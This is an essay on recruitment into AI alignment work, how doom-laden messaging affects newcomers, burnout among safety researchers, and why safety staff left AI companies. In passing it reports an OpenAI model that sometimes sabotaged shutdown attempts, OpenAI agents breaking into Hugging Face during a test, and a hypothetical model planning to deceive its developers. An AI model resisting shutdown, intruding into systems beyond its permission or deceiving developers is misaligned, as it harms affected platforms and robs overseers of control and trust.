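80,000 Hours now presents the danger from AI as closer and better documented than it did in 2022. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Benjamin Hilton expected substantial progress in AI "in the next few decades". In its replacement, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the organisation says powerful systems might arrive "very soon, possibly before 2030". According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, the 2022 article made a mostly theoretical case, whereas the new one draws on recent evidence. For example, the new article describes an OpenAI model that sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down.

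The organisation has changed its own priorities to match, announcing in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its new effort into helping people work on AGI. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd thinks it should have recommended AI work more strongly soon after ChatGPT came out.

80,000 Hours treats pessimism about alignment work as an objection readers may raise. It says that most researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and that some people consider progress virtually impossible unless AI development stops. It replies that it is "optimistic that this problem is tractable", and that because so much is at stake, many more people should perhaps work on the risk "even if you think the chance of success is low".

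80,000 Hours' reply is a better argument for working on AI risk than for doing technical research. It compares trying to reduce the danger with letting it play out, but a pessimist about alignment can also try to reduce the danger through policy. The same article lists 14 ways to help, including journalism, cybersecurity and donating part of a salary, so someone it persuades may never apply for a research job.

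In 80,000 Hours' interview of May 2026, Qureshi described someone who expects disaster soon, doubts that anyone will prevent it, and would rather spend the remaining time on things they enjoy. Todd agreed that the situation is scary, but said it is "not that helpful to dwell in the fear" and that people should ask what they can do. He also said he felt grateful to play any part in such an important moment. This is advice about how to live with the fear, and it gives such a person no reason to think disaster is more likely to be prevented.

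BlueDot Impact appeals more to distrust of the AI companies. The page for its main course, *AGI Strategy*, is aimed at people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan" and want to change that. The free 25-hour course covers what would lead to "extraordinary flourishing rather than catastrophic harm". BlueDot says in *About this blog* that "too few people are working to make it go well". This low opinion of the current effort is more likely than the other beliefs behind alignment pessimism to make a newcomer feel needed.

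The course became more sombre during 2026. In March the syllabus opened with a unit called "Racing to a Better Future", whose first session was "Imagining a better future". By September the first unit was "The Race to AGI", which opened with "What's at stake?" and included a session on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The last unit was "Start Contributing", so students still finished by planning what to do. One participant, who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praised this progression in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*.

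BlueDot presents more than one view of what to do. Before redesigning its courses, it talked to more than 50 experts, who disagreed about how soon dangerous systems would arrive and how costly it would be to control them. *Course portfolio vision* describes their proposals, which ranged from central government control of AI to spreading the technology widely while making society more resilient. Students who take the danger seriously can therefore plan quite different careers.

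University groups are another common point of entry. ML4Good (2026), which runs short residential bootcamps, looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as a university course or an event with a local group. These students may hear about the danger from a friend before reading anything by 80,000 Hours or BlueDot. There is little public record of what these friends say or how gloomy they sound.

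### What is the evidence that warnings attract people?

Training programmes mostly report where their participants went next and say much less about why they applied. The Coefficient Giving survey that credited field-building projects with influencing careers did not separate the effect of a frightening message from that of a helpful adviser, a grant or new friends.

Personal accounts suggest that the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. Bengio changed direction after ChatGPT came out. Todd had known about the risks for around 15 years but worked on building the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. He told Qureshi that he moved to AI, though not as a technical researcher, as his timelines shortened, after studying how each increase in computing power brought in the revenue to pay for the next. Both men were responding to a danger that seemed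 to be getting closer, and neither describes being drawn in by the thought that alignment would probably fail.

The closest evidence to a survey comes from interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. All but five had submitted papers to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates analysed the answers in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (2023).

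Of the 55 people with a recorded answer on whether they would work on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested, but Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If everyone without a recorded answer had said no, the share would be 13%. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive.

Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are large effects for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and the new action could be as small as reading a paper. Unlike a viral post, a long private conversation also lets a researcher raise doubts and get answers.

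The interviews also suggest that people's AGI timelines affect how they receive a warning. Those who accepted either argument were quite likely to believe that humanity would develop AGI. Of the 30 people who said at some point that it never would, nine later gave an estimate of when it might. Shermohammed and Gates advised recruiters to prepare for disagreement about timelines and to bring examples of what current systems can do. That must have become much easier since 2022.

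### Put off AI, or put off alignment research?

Warnings of catastrophe can keep people out of alignment research in several ways. Some people may avoid AI altogether, some may stop listening because the warning sounds exaggerated, and others may accept the warning but decide that alignment research is not worth doing. The hopelessness hypothesis predicts only the last of these reactions.

In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween 2023 letter in The Batch, Ng wrote that high-school students had become apprehensive about AI because they had heard it could wipe out humanity and did not want to contribute to that. He asked whether such talk was scaring students away from good careers.

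Ng reports what some students said, but not how many there were, how many of their classmates felt the same, or whether any of them chose another subject. The students were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a portfolio company of Ng's AI Fund. Ng argues in the same letter that some people have a financial incentive to spread fear, but an investor in AI education also has an incentive to keep students enthusiastic. He was also opposing proposals to license large AI models, so the letter is partly a political argument. The students may still have been worried, but the letter cannot show how common the worry is.

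Even if many students feel this way, the effect on alignment research could go in either direction. A student who does not want to help cause a catastrophe might be glad to help prevent one. But alignment teams recruit largely from people who already know machine learning. Suppose 1,000 students would have studied machine learning and 2% of them would have gone into alignment, for a total of 20 researchers. If talk of extinction drives away 200 students but raises the share to 3% among those who remain, the field gets 24 researchers. If the share stays at 2%, it gets 16. Ng's anecdote is about students who leave, so it can't be used to estimate how the share would change among those who stay.

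Gates's interviews give more detail on why people decline to do alignment research. Those who were not interested mostly said that the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other priorities and skills, or that they were not at the forefront of such research. Others wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems. Common objections to the argument about alignment were that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch any failure before release. Many researchers also assumed that companies or governments were already dealing with it.

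Despair is not among these common reasons. In 2022 most of the reluctant researchers seem to have stayed away because they were busy with other work, or because they thought things would turn out all right. Telling them how few people work on alignment might have made them more interested. But hopelessness can only deter people who already accept the danger, and Gates tended not to press those who didn't. Similar interviews with people who finished an AI safety course and then decided against the field would be much more informative.

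### What machine-learning researchers liked to read

Gates and a colleague, Collin Burns, also tested how researchers react to different ways of presenting the danger. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), they describe a pilot study of about 28 randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences. Everyone read or watched the same eight pieces and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The combined ranking, from most to least preferred, was:

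1. Jacob Steinhardt's posts on how AI systems change as they grow
2. Vael Gates's talk about the interviews with AI researchers
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's short essay on myths about AI risk
6. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard
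8. Joseph Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field. In their written comments, several disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or "an emphasis on fears". They wanted empirical evidence and less speculation. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces, which ranked lowest, were popular with effective altruists, so material that convinces people already in the movement may not persuade the experts the movement hopes to recruit.

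Gates's talk came second, so the ranking does not show that a frightening subject is enough to put researchers off. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the study pointed out that the whole talk is about alignment and existential risk, while Steinhardt's posts barely mention either. The talk presents the danger through the opinions of other machine-learning researchers, including their counterarguments, which may have made it seem less preachy.

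The study has other weaknesses. Participants could see who had written each piece, and they may have judged well-known machine-learning researchers more generously. Everyone had the same suggested reading order, with Carlsmith's talk before Cotra's essay and both before Gates's talk. Gates and Burns reported summary ratings without a statistical test, and a reader calculated that the gap in liking between the top two pieces, 5.7 against 5.4, could easily be due to chance.

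Most importantly, they measured whether people liked the material, not whether it changed their minds. A commenter guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on with the same career, but would leave Gates's talk knowing that alignment is a real research field. If so, the favourite could be a worse recruiting tool than the runner-up. Other commenters thought researchers were really objecting to the content. On this view, researchers prefer arguments about AI safety that leave out the most worrying claims, and changing the tone would not help.

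Softening the message may also affect what recruits work on. Another reader worried that gentle introductions would lead people to topics with little bearing on extinction. The opposing view was that researchers who start with an uncontroversial problem may reach the more alarming arguments on their own. Gates and Burns did not report what their participants worked on afterwards, so their study cannot show which view is right.

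Some recruiters already take a more technical or less direct approach. Anthropic's autumn 2026 call for its Residency, a research placement for established technical leaders, emphasised "critical research problems", mentors and computing power. It also offered pay equivalent to $350,000–$500,000 a year. When 80,000 Hours launched a video channel, it began with a story about the near future. Its team thought a video explaining why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on viewers already trusting them.

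### September 2026 as a natural test

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Emily Forlini, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million.

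An audience of that size could greatly enlarge a field with only about 600 technical researchers. If one view in 100,000 had led to an application to the MATS fellowship, MATS would have received 1,500 applications on top of the roughly 2,200 it had for summer 2026. If one view in a million had produced a working researcher, the field would have grown by a quarter. An opinion poll would not detect effects this small. A small discouraging effect on the few thousand people already considering the work would be enough to cancel out these gains.

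Several critics thought the post would frighten people without helping them act. Forlini wrote that it was "more likely to create anxiety than change", since Coxon named no project to stop and proposed no law. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, and she found no answer in the post. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". In fear-appeal research terms, the critics were describing a message with a severe threat and very little about efficacy.

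Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to consider whether to put their heads down or "call for different conditions". He was asking them to speak out, which they could do without joining an alignment team. Forlini thought the post might make it easier for other insiders to voice their discomfort, and others on social media told people to call their legislators. The post could therefore have prompted a lot of action without bringing anyone into alignment research.

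It may also have put off some of the experts whom alignment teams would like to hire. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complained in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that the views of risk that had reached the public were some of the most extreme. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks that AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, deserve debate. He also thinks Coxon acted in good faith. Like some of the researchers in the Gates and Burns study, he objects to the emphasis on extinction without dismissing AI safety.

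The existing recruitment figures are not enough to tell what happened after the post. MATS closed applications for its autumn 2026 fellowship on 7 June, three months before the post. Cambridge ERA:AI, a ten-week research fellowship, had a deadline of 13 September, five days after it. Its numbers might reflect a small effect, but applications to any programme tend to arrive just before the deadline, so a late rise would be hard to attribute to the post. BlueDot said it had trained "10,000+" people on a June copy of its *Technical AI Safety* page, and 12,000 by early December. Both totals are rounded, and the increase between them covers the months before September as well as those after.

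In October the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* announced a new introductory course, a sign that organisations expected more interest. But a new course can itself raise sign-ups, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the September publicity.

Other news also drew attention to AI around the time of Coxon's post. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention rose further when the heads of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast on the same day as the post. The Hugging Face incident had already alarmed many people in July. Lichtenberg also points to the public's growing hostility to data centres. In one poll, 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. People concerned mainly about electricity prices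 may share a post about extinction, but they are unlikely to retrain as alignment researchers.

A jump in applications after 8 September would thus be evidence about the effect of a whole month of alarming news. The interest would also need to last, since a research career takes years. Lichtenberg mentions the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Interest that comes from repetition may fade once the news moves on.

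BlueDot runs many groups of students, so it can measure this better than a fellowship with one deadline. To see whether interest jumped, it could compare weekly applications with those from the same weeks of 2025, adjusting for its earlier growth and its advertising. Completion rates would show how many of the alarmed newcomers finished the 25-hour course. BlueDot would also need to track how many went on to technical work, since people who learned about AI risk from a post about reckless companies may prefer to campaign against those companies.

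## Can researchers keep working when they expect to fail?

Some researchers keep working while expecting to fail, and a few say that acknowledging the poor odds steadied them. Burnout is common among people who work on AI risk and similar problems, but they report overwork, self-doubt and guilt more often than hopelessness. No study has followed pessimists and optimists over time to see who keeps working longer.

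### How common is burnout?

Several forum posts in the summer of 2026 cited worrying figures about the mental health of people in AI safety. The figures come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking. Greenberg described the survey that June to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours.

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Some worked on animal welfare or on building the effective altruism movement, so the results do not describe alignment researchers alone. Most were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. The median respondent picked six psychological problems from a list. Such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, according to 52% of respondents, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder.

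Burnout was one of the most common problems, reported by 59% of respondents. Only 29% chose hopelessness or depression, which were a single option in the survey. Even if everyone who chose that option also reported burnout, about half of the people with burnout did not choose it. Pessimism about the outcome therefore cannot fully explain burnout, and may explain only a small part of it.

The sample is too small for precise conclusions. Even if Greenberg had chosen people at random, the 29% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The survey also missed anyone who had already quit, and the 45% includes both people who thought about leaving and people who only wanted shorter hours.

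Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey let them report how much the work had harmed their mental health, but not that it had helped. Survivorship bias may make people helped by the work seem more common than they are.

One forum writer used an AI model to estimate how much of the field's total output is lost to poor mental health, and got 6–7%. The writer had only skimmed the calculation and guessed that the true figure was higher.

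### Is it the doom or the job?

A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety described six typical cases in a forum post, with the details changed to protect clients:

- Alex quits an engineering job at a company that fights ageing, because AGI will either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway.
- Bella has just learned about AI risk and is frightened of not knowing how much time is left. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes it worse.
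- Chang does interpretability research far from the field's main centres and has nobody nearby to talk to about it.
- Dmitry, a student, thinks about AI safety all the time until he burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't work.
- Ezra applies to many AI safety organisations. They all reject him, and he takes a job elsewhere to pay the bills.
- Francesca, an academic, finds the arguments convincing but starts to doubt them because many leading researchers dismiss the danger.

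Only Alex and Bella are suffering mainly because of what they expect AI to do, and neither is an alignment researcher. Ezra is the only one who gives up on a career in the field, and he does so because nobody will hire him. The therapist chose the cases to illustrate a range of problems, so they cannot show how common each problem is.

The danger can also wear people down without making them hopeless. A senior programme manager in the field suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work very long hours, because they find it hard to justify stopping when so much is at stake. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". That feeling comes from the size of the stakes, so people can have it even when they think the odds are good. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance of success might feel it more strongly than someone who gives it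 1%, because an extra hour of work seems more likely to matter.

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They said that newcomers often feel a kind of high at first, then live in a constant state of low-level emergency. Later, some alternate between frantic effort and collapse, and some grow hopeless as they realise the problem is harder than they had thought. This sequence may not be typical, since therapists see only people who seek help, but if it is, pessimism harms experienced researchers more than new ones.

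A small social world can make it harder to recover from burnout. One participant in a 2026 summer residency in the San Francisco Bay Area was fairly sure they would make a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a conventional career. An acquaintance thought workload alone did not explain it. The participant already had trouble separating work from private life, and the Bay Area scene made that harder.

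Other young professionals report similar problems without expecting the end of the world. One commenter on the survey used an AI model to find figures for early-career academics:

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% frequently |
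| Anxiety | 54% felt anxiety or worry | 17% or 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder, depending on the study |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% severely lonely, during the covid pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% or 27% had symptoms of depression, depending on the study |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% considered leaving or cutting back | 51% considered leaving over work-related mental health |

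These surveys used different questions, so small gaps between the columns mean little. The commenter argued that people in AI safety may prefer to blame their distress on the importance of the work, because that is more flattering than blaming long hours and competition for status.

Another reader objected that academics have bad pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded. If people in a richer field are just as unhappy, something else must be making them so, and the expectation of catastrophe is an obvious candidate. Bene replied that nobody knows how many people in AI safety have stable jobs. Many rely on a series of fellowships or grants that often last only a few months each, while postdoctoral researchers usually have funding for a year or more. Of the 18 MATS fellows the programme traced after their extension, three were unemployed five months later.

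The comparison with academia weakens the case that expecting doom is the main cause of distress, but it can't rule that out, because two fields can have the same rate of burnout for different reasons. A better test would compare people with the same job security and working hours but different estimates of the chance of success.

It may also be hard to remove the strain without removing some of the motivation. As another commenter pointed out, both can come from the same belief that the stakes are enormous and too few people are helping.

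### What "Death with Dignity" proposed

Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on 1 April 2022, presenting it as a new strategy for MIRI. It starts from the claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem" and will not even try very hard. MIRI had failed to solve it, and Yudkowsky thought Christiano's plans had no chance of working in time.

He was only slightly more positive about interpretability. At best, he wrote, it might let someone warn that a model could be planning to deceive its developers. The managers would ask what to do, but nobody would know how to build a model that wasn't dangerous. They would carry on because rivals were close behind and the warning was uncertain. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

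People who think humanity has almost no chance of surviving AI have little reason to keep working if their goal is survival, because doubling that chance still leaves it near zero. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that they aim to improve humanity's odds by whatever amount they can, which he called dying with more dignity and measured in log odds. By this standard, warnings that managers ignore and serious attempts at alignment that fail still count. Without such attempts, humanity would die wondering whether the problem had been easy.

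The change of goal was meant to prevent despair. In Brehm's theory of motivation, people stop trying when success looks impossible, so Yudkowsky replaced an impossible task with one that a researcher can make progress on this week. A reader who summarised the post saw three ways to overcome paralysis. People can change their psychology, which is very hard. They can persuade themselves that success is likely, but the false belief will distort their other judgments. Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky suggested, which the reader thought would distort their decisions less.

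Yudkowsky also acknowledged in the post that he might be wrong about something fundamental. If he were wrong in a way that made alignment easier, humanity could take advantage of that only if people had kept doing serious work. He warned readers not to set their hearts on this outcome.

Yudkowsky also wanted to prevent reckless plans. Someone who thinks everybody is about to die may support almost any scheme, believing there is nothing to lose. Yudkowsky replied that such schemes usually do harm and take resources from people trying to improve the real situation. He applied the same reasoning to lying and other breaches of ethics, arguing that a plan that will almost certainly fail is a poor excuse for doing something wrong. He said this made him "relatively safe" to be around while the world was ending.

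Yudkowsky did not ask for constant maximum effort. He had partly burned himself out in earlier years and did not regret it, but he had never meant to keep up that pace. The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is an April Fool's joke. He answers, "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to decide what to believe by working out what is true. At least one real reader took a long time to tell whether he was serious.

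### Steadying or giving up?

The post drew more than 500 comments. One of the most prominent replies rejected dignity as a goal whatever the odds of success, calling it emotionally "tantamount to giving up". The commenter doubted they would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future. In Brehm's terms, the new goal may be achievable but too uninspiring to justify much effort. Another reader proposed keeping the argument but replacing "dignity" with "heroism".

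Others found the post a relief. One reader, who did not share Yudkowsky's certainty of failure, compared giving up the belief that the work has to succeed to falling out of an illusion and feeling the ground underfoot, which they called "a more fun and joyful place to live". A second reader replied that this description of the ground did not feel true to them, and a third said it had been true for them at some times and false at others.

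Pessimism gave a few people a reason to join. One commenter said that the post, together with a report on an unpromising research plan, had convinced them that the experts had no idea what to do, so they would try to solve alignment themselves. They planned to spend four days seeing whether they could make progress, but expected alignment work to remain a hobby because they lived in Europe and knew of no suitable employers there. Another said the same had happened to them and that they had decided to reorganise their life "somewhat radically".

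These comments show that the same gloomy message can motivate one person and demoralise another. They don't establish which reaction is more common, since people who lost heart may have left without commenting. They also record how people felt soon after reading, which is weak evidence of what they did over the next few years.

Not everyone at MIRI adopted Yudkowsky's outlook. One colleague defended the post as useful to a substantial minority of people working on existential risk, but would not recommend its framing to everyone. The colleague expected people's minds to work differently and advised them to try several attitudes and keep whichever helped. The colleague also noted that most full-time alignment researchers had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky, and that the founders of such an immature field could easily be wrong. The few MIRI staff who answered Bensinger's survey a year earlier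 had also differed widely.

### Should leaders say how bad they think things are?

Critics of open despair argue that organisations usually work better when morale is good. One critic of MIRI asked why its leaders thought they were an exception, and wrote that if expressing despair helped a team reach its goals, people would call it good morale. The critic expected that MIRI could only answer that despair reflected the facts, but did not think facts dictate emotions so exactly.

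Someone replied that after years of failing to persuade optimists, who kept missing or avoiding the arguments for pessimism, some people decided to state those arguments as starkly as possible. The commenter conceded that this bluntness may have pushed others into an opposing camp.

The main argument for candour is that false reassurance reaches AI developers as well as potential alignment researchers. A commenter on "Death with Dignity" pointed out that telling people alignment is easy may attract researchers, but it also tells AI developers and their supporters that somebody else is taking care of the danger. For example, if a cheerful message brought in 50 researchers but also persuaded a company to release a dangerous model a year sooner, the field would be larger but have less time. Yudkowsky added that if good people lied to keep up morale, nobody could rely on what they said when they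 needed to coordinate.

Another reader objected to the word "lie" because most people who call alignment easy believe it. Sincere optimists disagree about the odds of success rather than choosing morale over honesty.

People who argue about this often confuse what leaders believe with how they express it. A director can tell staff that the chance of success is 5% and still explain calmly why the next experiment is worth doing. Yudkowsky himself told readers to have their breakdowns in private or with a trusted friend, because public hysteria would make accurate beliefs look foolish. He also thought years of trying not to panic people had achieved little.

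Leaders who speak candidly can still do damage if they are wrong, because newcomers may give a famous researcher's estimate more weight than it deserves. Leaders could reduce this risk by explaining their reasons and saying how far other experts disagree.

Gloomy leaders may also put people off by seeming strange. One commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and the people around him as cultlike. The brother had never taken the danger seriously, so he had not despaired of alignment. Another commenter replied that far fewer people would know about the problem without Yudkowsky. Both commenters may be right, but they offered only personal impressions.

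### When fatalism keeps people in their jobs

Hopelessness does not always make people leave. Jacob Coxon told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had discussed his departure from Anthropic with many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's course was dangerous. He thought the sense of resignation he had noticed among them kept them in their jobs, making their own work as safe as they could.

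Researchers who think their departure could slow the AI race have a reason to leave. That reason is weaker for those who are sure the company would replace them within a month, and they may also expect the replacement to be less careful. Pessimism about companies and governments can therefore make staying more attractive by making protest seem useless.

This complicates the prediction from Brehm's theory that losing faith in institutions brings people closer to quitting. Coxon's colleagues may have avoided quitting by taking on a smaller goal, since they can make one piece of work safer even if the race as a whole is out of control. In that respect they resemble followers of "Death with Dignity". But Yudkowsky wanted people to keep trying to improve humanity's odds, and a person who focuses only on their own work may stop looking for ways to do so.

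Fatalism could also be an excuse. A researcher who enjoys the work and earns a high salary has good reasons to stay, and may find it comforting to believe that leaving would be pointless. Bengio describes deceiving himself in a similar way. For years he told himself that the danger was remote and that others would fix it in time, because he needed to believe this to continue the research he loved. His excuse was optimistic, but like fatalism it lets a person keep the same job. Bengio now rejects the fatalism that Coxon described and tells researchers that they have a choice.

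Coxon's account is limited evidence about alignment research. He was explaining other people's motives after he had decided to leave. He had worked on pretraining, and he did not say how many of the colleagues he spoke to were alignment researchers. That matters because a fatalist who stays at the company to build more capable models does not add to the alignment field.

A company could test whether fatalism keeps people in their jobs by asking its alignment staff each year how likely they think success is, whether they think their own work matters, and whether they think leaving would change anything. If Coxon is right, people who think leaving would change nothing should stay longer than equally pessimistic colleagues who think it would make a difference.

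### What help is there, and does it work?

People in the field can find therapists and coaches through directories, one of which lists about 80 providers. Many fellowships have community health managers, who often have time only to respond to problems. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit, runs free peer-support groups that use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

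A standard therapy technique is to ask an anxious client to weigh the evidence for and against a fear, expecting the fear to shrink. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this doesn't help people who have already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. He recommends asking them instead how much fear would be useful. Rodriguez tried this during the interview and said she would reduce hers a lot, though not to zero.

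Greenberg also recommends acceptance, by which he means no longer fighting the thought that disaster may happen, but still working to prevent it. He compares this to a patient accepting that an illness will probably be fatal but still following the treatment. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice, except that Greenberg thinks anyone certain of doom is overconfident.

Rodriguez copes by focusing on the possible worlds where her work could make a difference and letting herself feel sad about the ones where it couldn't. Yudkowsky's warning about piling up hopeful assumptions applies to her approach too.

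Greenberg suggests behavioural activation for people who are depressed, which means doing worthwhile or enjoyable things before they feel like doing them. He calls it one of the most effective treatments for depression. But few of his respondents seemed to have clinical depression, so its success with patients does not show that it would keep a tired but healthy researcher in the field.

Rethink Wellbeing makes the most specific claim about results. Its operations lead said that, based on earlier groups drawn from a general effective altruist audience, the programme could add four to eight hours of productive work a week. That would be a large gain, but it is the provider's own estimate. People often join such groups when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved anyway.

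A shortage of help may not be the main problem. A coach who has been active in the movement for a decade reported that, outside conferences, only about a dozen people from it had contacted them in nearly five years, and that they took on fewer than half. Rethink Wellbeing also says it struggles to reach people. Some may not know that help exists, and others may fear that an outsider would dismiss their worries, as Bella's therapist did.

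Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Rethink Wellbeing could randomly assign half of its next applicants to start immediately and the rest to start three months later, then compare the two groups' burnout before the second group begins. To learn whether the programme affects persistence, it would also have to ask both groups how likely they think alignment is to succeed, and check a few years later who is still doing alignment research.

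## What reasons do researchers give when they leave?

Researchers who publicly explain why they left AI safety work mostly blame their employer or the race between AI companies. In six such accounts from 2020 to 2026, nobody gave the technical difficulty of alignment as their main reason, and at least three of the six people went on to do other work on AI safety. But most people who leave a job never publish their reasons, and those who have lost hope of solving alignment may be especially unlikely to.

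| Who left, and when | Their work | Main reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| rmoehn, March 2020 | Independent alignment research | Money ran out | Planned to work in software |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Head of alignment at OpenAI | OpenAI's priorities | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Steven Adler, late 2024 | Safety lead at OpenAI | The race to build AGI | Named no new job when he announced his exit |
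| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Conflict between values and actions | Hoped to study poetry |
| Joe Benton, August 2026 | Anthropic's safety team | The race, and too little outside scrutiny | METR |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI's culture | Published an essay calling for stricter safeguards |

Not all of them did technical alignment research. Robinson's main job was to explain the risks of OpenAI's models to the public, and Adler's job included safety programmes for product launches.

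### Running out of money

The clearest case of someone giving up alignment research had little to do with the odds of success. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) described a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher while living in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. Paul Christiano funded nine months of it. Two funds then rejected rmoehn's grant applications, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

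He mostly blamed himself. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and knew less mathematics and machine learning than his competitors, but he had tried to produce results and get hired before learning the basics. He had switched topics repeatedly, starting from scratch each time. He had also missed conferences where he might have met people who could vouch for him. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not raise the money to support himself during it.

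The post's full title tells other researchers that they had "better stay", and rmoehn wrote that he was not trying to persuade anyone to leave the field. His one complaint about the work itself was that he could tell whether software worked but doubted that his research was useful. He thought more feedback could have fixed that. He had lost some self-efficacy but never said that the work was futile.

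He returned in October 2020, seven months after the post, and began coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp. A later note on the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* suggests that he went on to help sponsor other people's projects.

### Complaints about the employer

Unlike rmoehn, Leike worked in a field with plenty of money, but he no longer trusted his company to put safety first. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to steer AI systems much smarter than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point.

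After leaving his job as OpenAI's head of alignment, he went to Anthropic, a rival company, to continue working on alignment. He would have had little reason to do so if he thought the problem was hopeless.

Robinson also objected to how OpenAI worked. He spent three and a half years there and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had grown by trial and error, and that failures would do more damage as its models became more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.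 OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's culture more than to any single decision. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken" there. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather heated retelling of the essay on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, he had never met a colleague at the company with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He concluded that pressure to improve would have to come from outside the company.

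Sharma's reasons are harder to classify. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) calls him Anthropic's safety lead, but he led only its research on safeguards. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself and at the company. This is partly a criticism of Anthropic and partly a personal reckoning. Of the six, Sharma seemed to be moving furthest from AI safety, but he did not say that alignment was impossible.

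### Complaints about the race

Adler and Benton were more concerned with competition among AI companies than with any one company's conduct. Adler left OpenAI after four years and said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He said that even a company that wants to be careful has to speed up if its rivals cut corners (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to need retirement savings. He hoped companies would be candid about the regulation needed to stop the race.

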